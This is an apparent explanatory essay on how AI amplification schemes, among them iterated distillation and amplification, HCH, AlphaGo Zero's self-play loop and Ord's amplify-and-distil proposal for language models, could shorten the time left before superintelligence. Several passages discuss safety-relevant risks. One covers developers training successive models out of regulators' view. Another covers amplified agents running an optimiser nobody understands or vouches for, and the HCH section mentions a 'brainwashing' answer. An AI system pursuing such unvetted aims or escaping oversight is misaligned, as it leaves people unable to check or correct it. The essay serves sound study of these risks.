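# How AI amplification schemes could shorten the effective time before superintelligence

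## What it means to shorten the effective time before superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) asked what would follow if someone built a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine would also be a better designer, and the process could repeat. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The AI at the end of this process is now usually called superintelligence, which means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

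Good (1962) had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning only one far faster than any before it, and guessed that the date would be 1978.

Neither version gives an account of pace. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as premises and a conclusion, and found that it depends mostly on the step from AI smarter than any person to AI vastly smarter. That step can fail. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or a scarce input limits the feedback loop.

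Good also pictured the machine arriving before the acceleration. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes a more gradual start. Researchers give small tasks to existing models, which makes the next model a little easier to build. That model can do harder tasks, so it helps more with the one after it. In this account, AI research could speed up a great deal before any superintelligence exists.

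Amplification schemes belong to this earlier stretch. An amplification scheme is any arrangement in which AI systems multiply the output of people or of other AI systems, and the gain goes into building better AI. Three kinds matter here:

- Iterated distillation and amplification makes a model more capable by spending more computation on each task, through search, longer reasoning or many cooperating copies. Developers then train a new model to produce the improved answers directly, and start the next round from there.
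- In a network of specialised AI services, many narrower systems each handle one part of AI development, such as writing code or testing a design. No single system has to be able to do the whole job.
- AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can work as engineers and researchers inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

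### Progress left and thinking time left

Effective time is time measured by how much people or machines can do in it. Two things are worth measuring, and an amplification scheme affects them differently.

One is the AI progress still to come. If researchers without any AI help would need ten years to get from today's systems to superintelligence, then ten human-paced years of progress remain, however long they take on the calendar. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) built their estimates this way in *Takeoff Forecast*. For each gap between two milestones, they guessed how long people alone would need, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips, and then estimated how much AI help would shorten that time. They allowed a median of four human-only years to get from an AI that codes better than any human to one that does all of AI research better than any human, unless the first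 AI already had the research skills. Their simulation put the calendar time at about 0.3 years. They have since replaced the model, but it is still useful to separate the remaining progress from the calendar time it takes.

The other measure is the human thinking time left, which is the hours people have to do safety research, check results, argue about rules and pass laws. A hundred safety researchers have a thousand person-years if superintelligence is ten years away, and 250 if it is two and a half years away.

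An AI amplification scheme can shorten the calendar time before superintelligence without reducing the amount of progress required. AI systems still have to work through the same discoveries and failed experiments, but they finish what would have been ten years of work at human pace in fewer calendar years. That also reduces how much thinking people can do before superintelligence arrives, unless they use AI to help them think.

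A thought experiment that Chalmers calls the "speed explosion" illustrates the split. He quotes a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of design work and human-level AI systems eventually take over the designing. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Ten doublings take the machines twenty years of work by their own clock, but just under four years pass for people outside. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the series at some point.

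The people outside cannot speed up at will. According to Anthropic, more intelligence does not let people hold an election before the constitution allows one, or learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting that long. The research organisation Forethought is worried about the same mismatch. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, and decisions that are hard to reverse arrive in quick succession. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes that capabilities might outrun technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

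### Converting progress into calendar time

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it, and it relates progress to calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by asking how many weeks a company would need without AI help to match one week of progress with it. If the company would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5, and a year of progress at the human pace takes a fifth of a calendar year.

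The multiplier will change as AI improves, so the conversion has to go slice by slice. Write P for progress in human-paced years and m(P) for the multiplier at that point. A small slice of progress dP then takes dP/m(P) of calendar time, and the total is the sum of the slices:

T = ∫ dP / m(P)

The integral runs from zero to the total remaining progress. Ord applies the same reasoning to the growth of capability itself, dividing each small gain by the speed at that level to get the time it takes, then adding up those times.

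The ten years and the rising multiplier in the table are assumptions made for illustration. The constant multiplier of 1.77 is Kwa's (2026) estimate for Anthropic.

| Illustrative case | Progress still to make | Calendar time | Thinking time of 100 unaided safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 human-paced years | 10 years | 1,000 person-years |
| Multiplier constant at 1.77 | 10 human-paced years | 5.6 years | just over 560 person-years |
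| Multiplier rising evenly from 1 to 10 | 10 human-paced years | about 2.6 years | about 260 person-years |

In the last row m(P) = 1 + 0.9P, and the integral comes to ln(10)/0.9, or 2.56 years. Dividing ten by the average multiplier of 5.5 gives 1.8 years, which is too short because more calendar time passes in the slow stretches than in the fast ones.

The rising multiplier also makes each human-paced year of progress take less time than the one before, from about eight and a half months for the first to about five and a half weeks for the last. The hundred safety researchers would have about 71 person-years to study the systems that appear during the first of those years, and about 10 to study those that appear during the last, just before superintelligence. The total of 260 person-years therefore makes the situation look better than it is, because most of that time comes before the systems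 that matter most exist.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of the human pace of progress, which is getting harder to observe. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *Takeoff Forecast*, used to assume that today's rate of progress matched what people would manage alone. In a 2026 update, the group called that assumption increasingly false because AI already contributes noticeably, and found that keeping it would have made its forecast timelines too short. Estimating the human pace from recent trends and then dividing by a multiplier counts part of the speed-up twice. The baseline also depends on whether the stock of computing power is fixed or growing, since ten years of work would produce different amounts of progress in each case.

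### Four claims that pass for one

"AI is speeding up AI research" can mean that people finish tasks faster, that researchers produce more, that AI progress is faster, or that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. These claims need different evidence, and only a multiplier on AI progress belongs in the formula above.

Speedups on tasks are the easiest to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with a coding agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher who ran the analysis thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

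One reason for the gap between speed and value is that people do more of the tasks that AI makes quick. A researcher who can get a chart or a small tool in ten minutes will ask for many that were never worth a day's work. Each one counts as a large time saving but adds little to the research. In the write-up of a survey on AI use, METR (2026) lists this among the reasons speed and value differ. Measures of speed can also understate value, because they miss valuable tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI. On balance, METR expects speed figures to overstate value.

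More output per researcher does not translate one for one into faster AI progress either, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not grow in step with researchers' output. Kwa estimated the overall effect using Anthropic's figures. The company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If coding had taken up about half of a researcher's time, that implies about 2.8 times as much research output per person. Accounting for computing power reduces this to the 1.77 in the table. Colleagues at METR dispute Kwa's assumptions, but using the eightfold figure in a forecast requires assumptions of this kind.

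A multiplier on AI progress could greatly reduce thinking time without an intelligence explosion. A constant multiplier of 1.77 would raise progress to a higher speed and hold it there, which would take more than four years off the ten in the example. Even a rising multiplier does not prove that there is an explosion, because it may rise only for as long as companies keep buying chips to run their AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing for one by holding such outside inputs fixed, including human labour and training compute, and asking whether AI progress would still accelerate. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where each gain in research ability adds enough productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain, however intelligent the system is by then. On a rough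 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each point of capability raises research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% that would be enough, though the feedback appears to be strengthening.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Most people call this "recursive self-improvement", but the term blurs these distinctions. A research note from METR observes that everyone who uses it means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but that they agree on nothing more. Some writers count any such feedback. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others for a process that runs without people.

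Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fade. By that definition it has existed for years. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

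The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" can shift within weeks, even in coverage of a single company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic published a stricter definition the following month. Around the same time, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped write that definition, distinguished two versions in a newsletter, both quoted in Cunningham's (2026) survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system designs its successor by itself, while in the "prosaic" version, the productivity of the AI companies compounds.

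Either of the two strict meanings can hold without the other. AI systems could take over every step of building their successors, yet progress could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the one before. The companies' productivity could also compound for some time while people still chose the research directions. Cunningham and colleagues abandoned the phrase as a technical term for this reason, and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

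## Iterated distillation and amplification: how the procedure works

Iterated distillation and amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge well. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed it in blog posts from 2016 onwards as a way to make powerful AI safe.

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing. In Go, the rules supply one, and in image recognition, people can supply one by labelling pictures. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) focuses on tasks where neither kind of signal is available, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One person cannot weigh all the consequences, and learning from results would mean waiting ten years for each data point. Developers in this position often use something they can measure instead, such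 as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimises hard for that may manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Training a system to copy people avoids some of this danger but limits the system to roughly human ability. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off in which giving a system more freedom to find new strategies can make it more capable but also makes it more likely to pursue something its developers did not want. Christiano hoped to keep most of the safety of imitation and still get well past human ability. The method also had to keep up with less careful ones, because competitive pressure would otherwise push developers towards unsafe systems.

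### One round of the loop

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives an example in which a model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but can answer simpler related questions. A person with twenty seconds and access to the model asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, then how much sugar does. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

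The full procedure does this many times and trains a new model on the results:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard for the current model and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers collect many of these questions and final answers, and train a new model to go straight from one to the other.
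5. The new model replaces the old one, and the person starts again with harder questions.

The first three steps are the amplification, and the fourth is the distillation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, writes it as a recursion. If H is the person and Aₙ is the model after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

H stays the same in every round while the assistants improve. After one round, the model can answer the salt question directly, so H can use that answer as part of answering a larger question.

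A comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculates how large a team each model would imitate if the imitation were perfect. If the first model is useless and the person always has two copies to help, A₁ imitates one person working alone, A₂ imitates a team of three, and Aₙ imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds, the team has 1,023 people, or about 1.1 billion with ten copies instead of two.

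In every round, producing a training answer takes only one person's effort and a few calls to the model. Without distillation, each answer in the tenth round would need the whole team.

The guest post lists some conditions for the scheme to work. Training has to produce a fast system that behaves as its overseer would have, without acquiring goals of its own. Combining many well-behaved copies must not produce a badly behaved whole. Some people, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as able as themselves, must also be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. This last condition is a very strong claim about human ability, and Christiano proposed a thought experiment to examine it.

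### HCH, the idealised limit

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

HCH is roughly what the loop would produce if distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped. Nobody could run it, but it is useful for finding the procedure's limits. Every amplified system is ultimately an arrangement of copies of H, so if no arrangement of copies could do a task, no number of training rounds would produce a system that could.

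The arrangement works only if each copy of Hugh passes on smaller questions than the one he received. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody answers it. If a chain of questions leads back to an earlier one, the definition also allows more than one solution. One reader suggested that a solution could be an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano accepted that bad solutions might exist and that someone would have to rule them out.

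Estimates of how much HCH could achieve are guesses. The same reader asked about a version with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can hand ten questions down to the next level. Christiano guessed that this would be about enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

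That tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or three million person-years. A model that had learned to give the tree's answers directly would deliver the result of all that work in one call, fitting an extreme amount of thinking into little calendar time. A real version would fall short of this. Christiano noted that it could be no more capable than the learning algorithm doing the imitating, and guessed that a version built on predicting people's answers would probably be less capable than that algorithm.

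### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether such a loop would train at all, since a model that learns from its own assisted answers could easily drift or stall. They used five algorithmic tasks. One was to find the shortest path between two points in a 64-point network. In another, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 shuffles.

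The shuffling task shows how the splitting works. A question about 20 shuffles becomes two questions about ten, the first asking where the item is after ten shuffles and the second asking where an item starting from that position goes after ten more. If σ is the shuffle and x is the item, then σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra shuffle for odd numbers. The splitter can look up the result of a single shuffle, so it can work out two or three without the model's help. Once the model has learned to answer questions about up to three shuffles, the splitter and the model together can answer questions about up to seven, then 15, 31 and 63. Each stage adds one level of splitting to those the model has already learned.

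A hand-written program, instead of a person, split the questions and combined the answers. A second network learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could call the program less often. Together, this network and the model then produced most of the training answers.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce the answers it learned from, but it needed far less outside help. Supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task.

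This is good evidence that the loop can be stable without anyone checking the final answers, and that learning to split a problem can take much less training than learning to solve it. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment doesn't test whether people can split real problems, because the researchers chose tasks with a known way of splitting them.

In the experiments, the model was also always a little less accurate than the assisted system it was copying. The assisted system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones, because several partial answers all had to be right. These losses in accuracy could matter more on problems with many more levels or vaguer answers. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they had explored the method only "in a preliminary way".

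### AlphaGo Zero

A year earlier, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had run the same kind of loop on the board game Go, with far more computing power. Previous versions of its AlphaGo program were first trained on thousands of human games. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the two halves of the loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Given a board position, a neural network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The amplification is a tree search that explores possible continuations, using the network to choose which ones to follow and to estimate how promising they are. The search ran 1,600 simulations for each move, taking about 0.4 seconds, and produced new move probabilities π that were usually much stronger than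 p. The program chose its moves this way until the game ended with a result z.

Distillation then adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. It does this by minimising

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights and the last term keeps them from growing too large. The improved network guides a stronger search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

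After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Training AlphaGo Lee had taken several months. After 72 hours, the researchers played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Search still added a lot of strength to a larger version trained for 40 days, which rated 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so the network alone was far weaker than the system it had learned from. But distillation had made it almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan without any lookahead. AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144 and used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

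Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, discovered the same algorithm independently and called it expert iteration. Their first version came out before the AlphaGo Zero paper, but after DeepMind had submitted that paper. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) credits both groups and Christiano with finding the idea separately.

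Anthony and colleagues, who worked on Hex, a simpler board game, explained that progress in each round depends on how much the search improves on the network and how much of that improvement the next network captures. In one of their tests, the network captured nearly all of it, winning 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. They then used this network to guide the search, which won 97% of games against the unguided version. Using the network made the search half as fast, but the benefit outweighed the lost speed, since doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search won only 56% of games.

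The search was also orders of magnitude slower than training the network, so most of the running time went into producing training examples. However, this work was easy to split across many machines.

Go is an unusually favourable case because every game has a winner, so the result z corrects the network whenever its evaluations drift. Christiano's scheme has no equivalent for a question about transit policy. In a discussion under his *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), which maps the Go program onto the scheme, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, adds that people judge a Go program on a single scale, so becoming more capable looks the same as doing more of what people want. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that the loop can raise capability quickly when there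 is a reliable score, but weak evidence about tasks without one.

### Do hard problems split into parts?

For those tasks, the scheme depends on people being able to break problems down. Christiano and colleagues thought this likely, partly because even a small gain is enough. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one, the next model can learn from the improvement. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be easy to do in parallel. Human organisations often do much better than individuals despite being held back by office politics, which the copies don't have.

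In *Capability amplification*, Christiano also posed one of the harder cases, which is how people who have never seen calculus, and who each have only one day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may not be long enough for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still need to write correct individual sentences. Christiano called this "a hard problem" and suggested studying a related one, in which people quickly evaluate arguments made by experts.

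The non-profit Ought tried a version of this with Roger Ebert's film reviews (Ought, 2020, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*). An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review rated individual steps of the argument without seeing the rest, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

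Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. Some judges saw only the claim, some saw the claim with quotations, and others saw one step of a longer argument that used subclaims to connect the claim to quotations.

| Form of the argument | Accepted claims that were true | True claims that judges accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
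| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Splitting up the argument helped judges tell true claims from false ones, since those who saw only the claim were guessing. The evidence that the extra layer of subclaims helped is much weaker. With it, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one. Ought also chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data, and under another reasonable way of pooling the judgments, accuracy with subclaims fell to 59%. Ought concluded that the results did not show whether the extra layer made a difference, whereas Christiano's scheme needs layer after layer to keep helping.

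Splitting can fail when judges overlook that a key piece of evidence is missing. This happened in eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed under the alternative settings. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The clues to this were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could include them all. Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help, but had not yet tried them.

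Yudkowsky had raised a more basic doubt in 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. He asked how a group of agents who could each learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks. The only way he could see was for the agents to follow rules that amounted to running a much smarter program, which none of them understood.

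Their good intentions would then have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky compared them to the person in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding the language and so has no influence over what the room's answers mean. Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could achieve much, and was unsure whether people of below-average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

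Christiano replied that systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimisation. The plan was to start with agents that had none of these and make them more capable without adding any, so the safety argument had never relied on good parts always making a good whole. He accepted that the plan would fail if the agents ended up running a dangerous optimiser. He thought the real disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by experiment, starting with simple tasks on which the two had different intuitions.

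They disagreed less about imitation. Yudkowsky argued that imitating something exactly can be harder than outperforming it. A person, for example, is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate people perfectly might therefore have to be superhuman already, in which case the dangerous system would come before the safe one. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible. The plan relied instead on having a smarter system inspect the one in training, and on methods for making the trained system's worst behaviour less likely. Christiano called both hard problems but was not yet pessimistic about either.

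Neither side had evidence that could settle the dispute over splitting. Ought's trees had only two levels, and the tasks in the 2018 experiments were designed to be easy to split. One outcome Yudkowsky feared was that a group of agents would end up running a smarter program that none of them understood. The group would still have become more capable, which is what matters for the pace of AI progress, even though nobody could vouch for its aims.

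### How the scheme could shorten the time left

One way amplification could shorten the time before superintelligence is by making it easier to surpass human ability. Developers would no longer need people who can do a task or judge the result, only people who can split the task up and combine the answers. The 2018 experiments suggest that this could take far fewer human examples. The speed of the loop then depends on how long it takes to produce the amplified answers and train on them. This was very fast in Go, but nobody knows how long it would take for problems that people have to split by hand. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* expects the finished model to need about as much compute to run as one trained by ordinary methods, but doesn't estimate how much training would need. Ord has since argued that applying the loop to language models could make their abilities grow explosively.

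Developers who cannot tell whether a stronger system is doing what people want have some reason to hold it back, and the scheme could also remove that reason. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky guessed that the extra work needed to make advanced AI safe could plausibly add two years to its development. By that estimate, a method that made this work unnecessary would bring superintelligence up to two years closer, at least for developers who would otherwise have waited.

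Christiano was aiming for something like this, and thought that a safe method even ten times slower than its rivals would be "almost totally doomed". Others expected a large slowdown. Ofer, a commenter on Christiano's post about AlphaGo Zero, considered a narrow version of the scheme that distils by supervised learning. Ofer gave a 5% chance that a company using it would need at most twice as long to build human-level AI as one that ignored safety, and a 30% chance that it would need at most ten times as long. If the slowdown were large, careful developers would still have to wait, and their less careful competitors would determine when superintelligence arrived.

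The loop can make AI more capable even if the safety argument is wrong. Where a computer can check the answers, as in Go, developers can run the loop without anyone splitting questions or supervising the result. AI progress would then speed up while the safety concerns that give a reason to wait remained, and people would have less time to address them unless AI also sped up safety research.

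## Amplify and distil applied to language models

In a February 2025 essay published by Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the loop behind AlphaGo Zero could also work for large language models. Companies had improved these models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. By late 2024, press reports suggested that bigger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model could solve harder maths problems by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Ord considered what would happen if companies used that extra reasoning to train the next model.

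### Ord's loop

The loop starts with an ordinary model, M₀, such as GPT-4o. Developers let it reason at great length about many problems and keep the final answers. They then train a successor, M₁, to give those answers without the reasoning. M₁ could be a new model or M₀ with further training. If this works, M₁ is more capable than M₀ without needing more computation per answer. Its long reasoning should also be better, because every step starts from a better first guess. Developers can therefore use M₁'s reasoned answers to train M₂, and so on.

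Ord thought that each round could be much shorter than the gap between major pretraining runs. By the essay's figures, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days and updated its network after every 25,000, so it went through more than 1,100 rounds of about 50 minutes each. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined a company replacing its language model perhaps every hour. The company would also pay for the long reasoning only once, during training, instead of every time a customer asked a question.

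Much of this could happen out of public view. Ord read the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight of a model only once a company deploys it, so a company could go through many rounds before anyone outside knew. The public and policymakers could not try the best models or tell whether the time to transformative AI was shrinking. They would have less time to think, and some of it would pass before they knew they needed it. Ord suggested requiring companies to disclose what their best models can do and what they plan to build next.

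The essay also lists ways the loop could fail. It might plateau quickly, or need a much larger model each time to absorb the gains. Each round might take too long, or the loop might need too many rounds. Overcoming the obstacles might take years of engineering. The loop might work in maths and coding but nowhere else. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the literal procedure had "maybe" a 10% chance of working, but thought there was a substantial possibility that something like it would work.

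### How close current training comes

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it maths, coding and logic problems that a computer could mark. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earned a reward, and training adjusted the model according to each attempt's "advantage":

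Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 attempts. In a case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and four attempts are correct, the advantage is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

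DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of training. It saw no human-written reasoning during this stage.

R1-Zero's training is close to Ord's loop. Writing many long attempts and picking out the correct ones is a form of amplification, and updating the model on them is a form of distillation. But R1-Zero learned to produce the reasoning as well as the answer, and its responses grew longer throughout training, whereas the successor in Ord's version learns to produce the answer without the reasoning.

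DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on the reasoning of its finished model, R1, and they outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. This reduces the compute needed for good reasoning, but it transfers ability from a strong model to weaker ones, whereas Ord's loop requires a successor that is better than its teacher.

Another route is to put AI-written material into the pretraining data. Ord suggested having reasoning models write large numbers of proofs and programs, then keeping the ones that pass a check. A cruder version already happens by accident. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

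*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) is closer to the literal proposal. It trained a small model to revise its own attempts, then to give the improved answer directly. Responses became longer in the first phase and shorter in the second, as Ord's loop requires. Progress levelled off after about 400 steps of the second phase, but continuing with the improved model as the new teacher added at least another three percentage points.

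### What each round adds

In most of the 2026 experiments that ran several rounds, the gains shrank quickly. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a model with three billion parameters started at 55.5% on a maths benchmark. It reached 58.6% after one round, 61.2% after two and 62.1% after three, then fell to 61.0% after the fourth. Each round used about the same resources as the one before, so the resources needed for each extra point rose steeply.

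*ImProver 2* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that learned to tidy up formal mathematical proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds. The paper's explanation is that the model had by then absorbed the most common and useful ways of rewriting a proof, so later rounds produced little that was new. *Better, Faster* (2026) compared methods over five rounds on medical exam questions. Two older methods improved and then got worse, possibly because the model kept practising problems it found easy. A new method that collected harder examples kept improving, but by less each round.

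Repeated distillation can also make a model worse. *ReSAIL* (2026) studied agents trained by having a copy of the model with extra hints teach a copy without them. The standard method trains only the copy without hints, so the model can lose its ability to use hints and become a worse teacher in the next round. Changing the training largely prevented the resulting collapse.

Gains can be large when a model starts far below its potential. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 21% to 66% on four sets of competition problems in 30 training steps. Over the next 20 steps, its answers became about a quarter longer, but its score fell by a point.

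All of these models are small, and a company with far more computing power and a larger supply of problems could probably keep going for longer. Still, none of these experiments resembles AlphaGo Zero's thousand rounds. Progress often resumed only after researchers changed the method. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), for example, a new kind of self-distillation added 4.9 points after ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled. If every few rounds require a new idea, progress depends on how fast people or AI systems find those ideas, and shortening each round to an hour would not speed it up much.

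### New ability or better odds

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

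1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt almost always fails on its first try, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Many attempts therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but the models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it. In another run, training raised the score with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to follow reasoning they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger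 model widened that range.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that lucky guesses could distort such a test, because a model with enough attempts will sometimes get the right answer by chance. Yue and colleagues checked by hand 25 hard school maths problems that the untrained model had solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

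The result extends to agents. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent, on three benchmarks that involve tools and many steps. By the paper's measure, post-training reduced what a model gained from extra attempts in 36 of 42 cases. The table gives the results for a model with 31 billion parameters on a simulated shopping site.

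| Outcome over 128 attempts | Tasks before post-training | Tasks after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

On these tasks, the untrained versions of larger models needed fewer attempts to overtake the trained versions. The smallest untrained model had not caught up after 128 attempts, but the one in the table overtook its trained version after about three. These comparisons cover all of post-training, not only reinforcement learning, and the researchers turned off long reasoning in the trained models.

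The narrowing matters for Ord's loop because amplification depends on variety. Trying a problem 128 times helps only if the attempts differ and some succeed. If a round of training leaves the model always or never solving problems it used to solve sometimes, the next round has less to gain from repeated attempts. Oh and colleagues reduced the narrowing by making the model's attempts at hard problems more varied during training, so it may be partly avoidable.

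Much of the limit follows from the formula for the advantage. When the model cannot yet solve a problem and all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

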